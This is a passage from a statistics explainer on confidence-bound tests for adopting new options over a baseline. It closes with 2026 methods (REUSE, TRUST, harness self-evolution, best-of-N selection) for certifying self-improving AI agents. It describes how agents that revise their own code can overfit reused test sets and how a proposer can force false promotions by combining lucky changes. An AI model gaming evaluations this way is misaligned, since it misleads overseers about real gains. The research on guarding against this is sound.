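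Neither method lets the decision-maker limit the chance of recommending an infeasible arm. The decision-maker can add such a limit by applying the LCB test to the arm the algorithm recommends and keeping the baseline if that arm fails. The bounds must be anytime-valid because an adaptive algorithm decides as it runs how many samples each attribute gets. In the grouped problem, the arm passes if every attribute's LCB is above the threshold. δ has to be divided among the K arms but not among their attributes, because an infeasible arm has at least one attribute at or below the threshold and can pass only if the bound for that attribute fails.

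## When the baseline is estimated or keeps changing

So far we have assumed that μ0 is known. In practice, the decision-maker usually estimates it by averaging past results or new samples of the current option. The LCB test still works if it also allows for the error in that estimate.

### A baseline taken from past records

Suppose the current option has a record of m past results with sample average μ̂0. The decision-maker can set aside a part δ₀ of the error level for the record and compute an upper confidence bound on the baseline:

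UCB₀ = μ̂0 + √(2 log(1/δ₀) / m).

An arm then passes only if its LCB is above UCB₀. If both bounds hold, μ₀ ≤ UCB₀ < LCBₐ ≤ μₐ, so the arm is better than the baseline. The record is complete before the test begins, so its bound can use the narrower single-look radius.

If the baseline is estimated from 10,000 past results with standard deviation 1, and half of δ = 0.05 is reserved for error in that estimate, the margin is 0.027. Further samples of the new arm do not shrink it. If μ̂0 equals μ0, an arm with a gap of 0.02 will therefore almost never pass, however long the test runs. The margin matters little for a gap of 0.3, where a typical run with Kano and colleagues' radius takes about 516 pulls instead of 400. For a gap of 0.05, it takes about 115,000 instead of 20,700.

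Only a longer record can reduce this limit. Even if the new arm's mean were known exactly, the arm would need a gap of about 0.033 to pass 95 percent of the time under any test with a 5 percent error level.

Treating μ̂0 as exact is unsafe. With 100 past results, μ̂0 has a 16 percent chance of being at least 0.1 too low. An arm just under 0.1 worse than the baseline would then eventually pass, because its LCB approaches its true mean, which is above μ̂0.

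The bound covers only random error in the record. If the record comes from a bad year, the baseline looks lower than it is and harmful switches become more likely. If the current option won an earlier test and its record includes the results that made it win, its average is probably too high, which makes the new test stricter than necessary but not unsafe.

### Sampling the baseline alongside an arm

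To avoid relying on old data, the decision-maker can sample the current option during the test. The quantity of interest is then the difference between two sample averages. With nₐ pulls of the arm and n₀ of the baseline, its variance is

1/nₐ + 1/n₀.

For a fixed total of N samples, the variance of the estimated difference is smallest when the arm and the baseline each get N/2, which gives 4/N. If the baseline were known, all N samples could go to the arm and the variance would be 1/N. Matching that precision with an unknown baseline takes four times as many samples. A factor of two comes from splitting the samples between two options, and another factor of two comes from the noise in the second average.

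The theoretical minimum rises by the same factor, from 2 log(1/δ)/Δ² to 8 log(1/δ)/Δ². For arm 1 of the running example at δ = 0.05, that is 96 samples instead of 24.

A simple way to run the test is to pull the arm and the baseline in pairs and treat each difference as one reward with standard deviation √2. The earlier safety proof then applies with a known baseline of 0. With Kano and colleagues' radius, arm 1 typically passes after 276 pairs, or 552 samples, compared with 126 samples when the baseline is known. Requiring the arm's LCB to exceed a separate UCB for the baseline would take about 1,200 samples.

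Pairing can reduce the number of samples far more when both options are tested under the same conditions. If their rewards in a pair have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75 the total number of samples is the same as with a known baseline, and at higher correlations it is lower. Nelson and Goldsman's warning about shared inputs applies to comparisons with a fixed number, where the shared variation does not cancel.

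Testing two versions of a program on the same tasks can reduce the variance of the difference between their outcomes. Suppose each version solves 80 percent of tasks. The variance of the difference between two outcomes is 0.32 if the versions attempt separate tasks, but 0.10 if they attempt the same tasks and disagree on 10 percent of them.

### One control for several arms

With K arms, one set of baseline samples can serve every comparison. This shared control deserves more samples than any single arm, because its error enters all K comparisons. Let each arm get n samples and the control n₀. Minimizing 1/n + 1/n₀ for a fixed total Kn + n₀ gives

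n₀ = √K · n.

The rule goes back to Dunnett's 1955 work on comparing several treatments with a control. Sampling the control once more adds one sample to the total, while sampling every arm once more adds K. At the optimum, both give the same gain in precision per sample.

| Arms | Control samples per arm sample | Total relative to a known baseline | Total with equal samples for all |
|---|---|---|---|
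| 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

With many arms, not knowing the baseline adds little to the total number of samples, provided that the control gets its larger share. The rule for setting that share assumes that every arm must be compared with the control equally precisely. A procedure that stops at the first good arm soon samples mostly one or two candidates, and the best ratio then moves back toward one control sample for each arm sample.

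A shared control also correlates the arms' errors. If the control's sample mean is low by chance, every arm looks better by comparison, so false passes tend to occur together. Dividing δ among the arms still bounds the probability of at least one false pass, since the union bound doesn't require independence.

### When the winner becomes the next baseline

Organizations usually test repeatedly. An option that passes becomes the current option, and the next challengers have to beat it. The results from its test are a poor basis for the new baseline. Suppose arm 1 passes after 126 pulls with an average of 0.5 and a confidence interval from about 0 to about 1. Using the lower end as the new baseline would let arm 2 replace it, even though arm 2 is worse by 0.2. Using the upper end would be safe, but hardly any challenger could pass. The natural solution is to keep sampling arm 1, which takes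 little extra effort because it is now in use.

The risk of a harmful switch also grows with the number of rounds. If no challenger in 20 independent rounds is better than the baseline, and each round has at most a 5 percent chance of a harmful switch, the chance of at least one is up to 64 percent. Each harmful switch lowers the standard that later challengers must meet.

To bound the total risk, the decision-maker assigns round t an error level δₜ, with the levels adding up to at most δ. If each round uses fresh data, the chance of a harmful switch in round t is at most δₜ whatever happened earlier, so the chance of any harmful switch across all rounds is at most δ. When every bound holds, the final option beats the original by at least the sum of the margins by which the winners' lower bounds exceeded their baselines.

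Splitting δ = 0.05 equally across 20 planned rounds leaves 0.0025 for each, which doubles the minimum number of samples per round compared with a single test. With 200 rounds, the minimum is 2.8 times that of a single test. If the number of rounds is unknown, round t can use δₜ = δ/(t(t + 1)), because these levels add up to δ over infinitely many rounds. The minimum for round 200 is then about 4.5 times that of a single test.

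### Why reused test data breaks the proof

Fresh data can be expensive, so developers often judge every new version on the same test set. In the safety proof, each arm's rewards were a list fixed in advance, which the sampling rule could reveal but not change. This no longer holds if someone designs a new arm after seeing how earlier arms did on the same data. The new arm's list then depends on that data, and the list's average may be far above the arm's true mean.

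Suppose a developer tries many small changes to a program, none of which has any effect on average. By luck, some score one standard error above zero on the test set. The developer combines 25 of these, and their effects add up. The combination scores 25 of the original standard errors above zero, but the standard error of the sum is only √25 = 5 of them, so the combination appears better by five standard errors. This would happen by chance about three times in ten million if the developer had chosen the combination before seeing the scores. The advantage would vanish on new data.

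Dividing δ among the rounds does not solve this, because the test in each round still requires a candidate that does not depend on the test data. The problem has become pressing for AI agents that revise their own prompts, code or tools, since they can propose hundreds of changes and use the test results to choose the next ones. Several papers from late 2026 apply forms of the LCB test to such agents.

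### REUSE: one test set and only accept-or-reject answers

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to keep a guarantee while using one test set throughout. Its method, REUSE, relies on two assumptions. The test tasks must be a random sample, independent of everything that shaped the search at the start. After that, the program that proposes changes may learn from the test set only which candidates passed, not their scores, though it may use any other data.

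The second assumption makes the problem countable. Any given sequence of accept-or-reject decisions leads to the same candidates, whatever the test data are. One can therefore list every possible sequence before the test and treat each comparison that could arise as an ordinary test of a fixed candidate. With K candidates per round and p promotions before round t, the number of possible sequences is C(t − 1, p)·Kᵖ, where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose the promotion rounds. REUSE gives each comparison the error level

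δ / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p + 1)].

These shares add up to at most δ over all rounds, histories and candidates, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

For pass-or-fail tasks, REUSE uses only the tasks on which the candidate and the current system disagree. If the candidate wins 70 of 100 such tasks, the chance of a fair coin doing at least that well is about 0.00004. REUSE uses half of each share for this test and half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. In round 1 with eight candidates, the cutoff is 0.0008, so the candidate passes. In round 50 after three promotions, more than nine million histories are possible and the cutoff is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

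Sun and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the smallest improvement the test can reliably detect. If the two systems disagree on 10 percent of 10,000 tasks, this minimum rises from 1.2 percentage points in round 1 to 2.6 in round 50. Some increase is unavoidable. For a broad class of threshold rules, they prove that if the threshold grows too slowly, a proposer that learns only the decisions can force a false promotion with probability approaching 1. In their proof, the proposer does this by combining lucky changes.

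In their experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts forest types from map data. Each run had 200 rounds and reused 2,000 or 10,000 test examples. A separate set of 50,000 examples was used to estimate whether each promotion was a real improvement. The table shows results for both test-set sizes, smaller first.

| Rule for promotion | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final improvement, in points |
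|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score above the current system | 13.0 / 14.2 | 75 / 71 | 7.04 / 7.19 |
| 5 percent test for each candidate | 6.4 / 8.1 | 4 / 3 | 6.45 / 7.23 |
| 5 percent divided among all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 / 6.5 | 0 / 0 | 2.35 / 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 / 5.9 | 0 / 0 | 7.02 / 7.19 |

The highest rate of false promotions was 20.7 percent, from a rule that promotes by score alone and draws its starting points from the four best systems so far. REUSE made no false promotions and ended with about the same performance as the best rules.

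REUSE had an advantage the other rules lacked. It improved a draft using 20,000 development examples and submitted it to the test set only when the development results looked clearly better. Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE that tested one candidate in every round. That version made 1.0 and 3.3 promotions per run, fewer than the rule that divides 5 percent among all comparisons. Most of REUSE's progress therefore seems to come from testing rarely.

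Only submissions count as rounds, and each has a single candidate. The fourth submission after three promotions gets an error level of 0.000125, about ten billion times the share in the round-50 example. In a follow-up with ten new runs, REUSE used the test set 4.3 times and promoted 2.9 times per run on average. SEE similarly separates finding from certifying.

In those ten runs, the guaranteed improvement, which is the sum of the lower bounds, averaged 0.74 points, much less than the estimated improvement of 6.38. Comparing the final system directly with the original can give a tighter bound, because it subtracts one margin instead of one for every promotion.

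### Fresh data for each change

A second September paper, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), assumes that developers can collect new test tasks. It studies agents that rewrite their harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. These agents usually learn from tasks they failed, so a change may fix those tasks but worsen performance on others.

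Their rule looks at the two effects separately. Let Z be the current agent's failure rate, and L the contribution of the failed tasks to the overall gain. On the other tasks, let d be the largest average change, up or down, that the rule allows. Then

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)d.

If the agent fails 40 percent of tasks and a change raises its average reward on them by 0.2, L is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the average change on the remaining tasks is at most 0.05, those tasks can lower the overall average by at most 0.03, so the gain is at least 0.05. The rule estimates these quantities from test data, subtracts error margins, and accepts a change only if the gain is still positive.

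The guarantee requires rewards between 0 and 1, a stable distribution of tasks, separate data for designing and testing changes, and fresh comparison data after each adoption. Under these conditions, a preset limit applies in each round to the chance of accepting a change whose gain is below its guaranteed minimum. Both these limits and the guaranteed gains add up over the rounds, even though later changes depend on earlier ones.

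The rule stops working when performance is close to perfect because it counts the full allowed change d as a loss. With pass-or-fail tasks and d = 0.05, it can't approve anything once the failure rate falls below about 4.8 percent, even with perfect measurements. A variant that subtracts only the measured losses can continue below that rate, but Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of test runs must grow at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the remaining distance to a perfect score.

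### TRUST: limiting the share of bad updates

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (November 2026), Gao, Qi and Cui accept a weaker guarantee so that more updates can pass. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are bad (the false discovery rate) rather than the probability of accepting any bad update. An update counts as bad only if it lowers the average score by at least a tolerance ε.

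TRUST uses a betting test like the one described earlier. The candidate and the current agent attempt the same tasks, and imaginary money grows when the candidate does better than the tolerance requires. TRUST accepts the update once the money reaches 1/αₜ, where αₜ is the error level for round t. If the agent has already accepted R updates, round t takes αₜ/(R + 1) from the total budget q. This amount is enough because a bad update accepted now will make up at most 1/(R + 1) of all accepted updates. These amounts add up to at most q, so the expected share of bad updates among those accepted is also at most q.

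Dividing q = 0.30 evenly over 30 rounds gives each round 0.01. If no other cap applies, the money must reach 100 for the first acceptance, but only 20 once four candidates have been accepted. A language model can move budget toward promising candidates, and its mistakes don't affect the guarantee because it makes each allocation before the test.

TRUST also reuses test tasks. To compensate, it raises the standard by an amount β, weighted by the chance that a task has appeared before. The proof assumes that reuse inflates results by no more than this increase, but Gao and colleagues do not provide a way to find the right β from data. REUSE does not require such a number, but it must hide the scores.

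The tolerance is another weakness over a long chain of updates, because the losses it allows can add up. Gao and colleagues set ε = 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so five accepted updates could each lose almost 0.10 without counting as errors. This did not happen in their experiments, where the largest drop in performance during a run averaged 0.05 percentage points.

Those experiments covered two language models and three sets of tasks: questions that require combining several documents, reading problems with arithmetic, and programming problems. Each run had 30 rounds with 200 validation tasks and 300 held-out test tasks. The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and task set, with five runs of each. PACE is an earlier betting test that limits errors in each round separately. SGM-H and SGM-B limit the chance of any error over the whole run.

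| Rule | Accepted updates that did not improve the agent | Improving candidates accepted | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| SGM-H | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| SGM-B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |

The bad shares in the table count every accepted update that failed to improve the agent, which is a stricter definition than the one in the guarantee. In one of the six combinations, the correction for reuse reduced the bad share from 23 percent with β = 0 to 10 percent with β = 0.01 and zero with β = 0.03.

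### Choosing how many answers a model samples

The LCB test can also help choose how to use a fixed model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a scoring model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N raises the score, but also the chance of finding a bad answer that the scoring model overrates. The natural baseline is N = 1, which uses the model's first answer.

In October, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a rule in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* that uses past answers of known quality to choose N. For each N on a preset list, the rule computes a lower confidence bound (LCB) on the improvement over N = 1, adjusted for the search over the whole list. It picks the N with the highest LCB, or N = 1 if no LCB is positive.

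The baseline and the alternatives share the same records, and the method gives each past answer a different weight for each N. If an answer scores higher than a fraction F of the model's answers and there are no ties, best-of-N is N·F^(N − 1) times as likely as a single draw to return it, and this ratio is the answer's weight. For N = 4, the median answer gets weight 0.5 and a top answer nearly 4. For large N, almost all the weight falls on a few top answers. In the experiments, 3,973 prompts provided about as much information at N = 256 as 25 equally weighted ones.

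The guarantee is asymptotic. The probability of doing worse than N = 1 is at most δ plus an error that disappears as the number of records grows, but the error has no bound for a given number of records and can be large. On school mathematics problems with the model Qwen3.5-4B and a weak scoring model, N = 1 was the best choice. Picking the N with the highest estimated value did worse than N = 1 in 73 percent of repetitions. The LCB rule lowered this to 14 percent, still nearly three times the nominal 5 percent.

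### Real improvements that the tests reject

The main objection to all these methods is that a strict test rejects many real improvements, and the experiments largely confirm this. TRUST missed about 86 percent of the improving candidates and PACE about 92 percent, while SGM-B accepted nothing in 30 runs. These shares are approximate, since each rule leads to different later candidates and 300 test tasks can't reliably identify small improvements, but the pattern is too strong for noise to explain.

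Cai and colleagues' experiment with data-science programming problems supports the same conclusion. Agents produced 288 modifications, and about 95 of them met the target when the researchers retested them on other tasks. Only two of those had passed the original validation. Some of the others may not have been real improvements, because the second estimates were noisy and the target allowed an average change of 0.50 on tasks the agent already handled well, so meeting it did not guarantee an overall gain. When the researchers ran further tests on three promising candidates that the agents had not adopted, they confirmed one as a real improvement.

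Much of the problem comes from small samples. The original validation used 48 tasks in each setting. For pass-or-fail results, that gives a single-look 95 percent bound based only on the range a radius of about 0.18, while the target was a contribution of 0.05. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the rule that divided 5 percent among 1,600 comparisons achieved only a third of the possible improvement with 2,000 test examples, but almost all of it with 10,000.

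A method can miss most improvements and still end with a system that is at least as good. The rule that accepts any higher score accepted more than three times as large a share of the improving candidates as TRUST did, yet TRUST's final gain was slightly larger. A rejected idea can return later or become part of a bigger change that is easier to certify, whereas a harmful update stays until something replaces it. This advantage depends on good proposals continuing to arrive. A firm with five candidate campaigns and no plans for more loses the whole benefit of any good one it rejects.

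The loss from caution is easier to see when a choice is made only once. With a good scoring model, best-of-N improved Qwen3.5-4B by 2.91 points when Schweisthal and colleagues picked the N with the highest estimated value, and by 2.23 points when they used the LCB rule. A less precise estimator reduced harmful choices to 1 percent in the difficult case, but its LCB rule kept only 0.38 of a possible 3.11 points with the good scoring model.

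Whether a strict test is worth using also depends on how much a temporary loss matters. Accepting any higher score led to nearly the same final performance as REUSE and TRUST, so a developer who can easily undo changes may not need either method. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the largest drop during a run averaged 5 points under that rule, about a hundred times as much as under TRUST. Such a drop can matter more than the final score if people rely on the system throughout the process.
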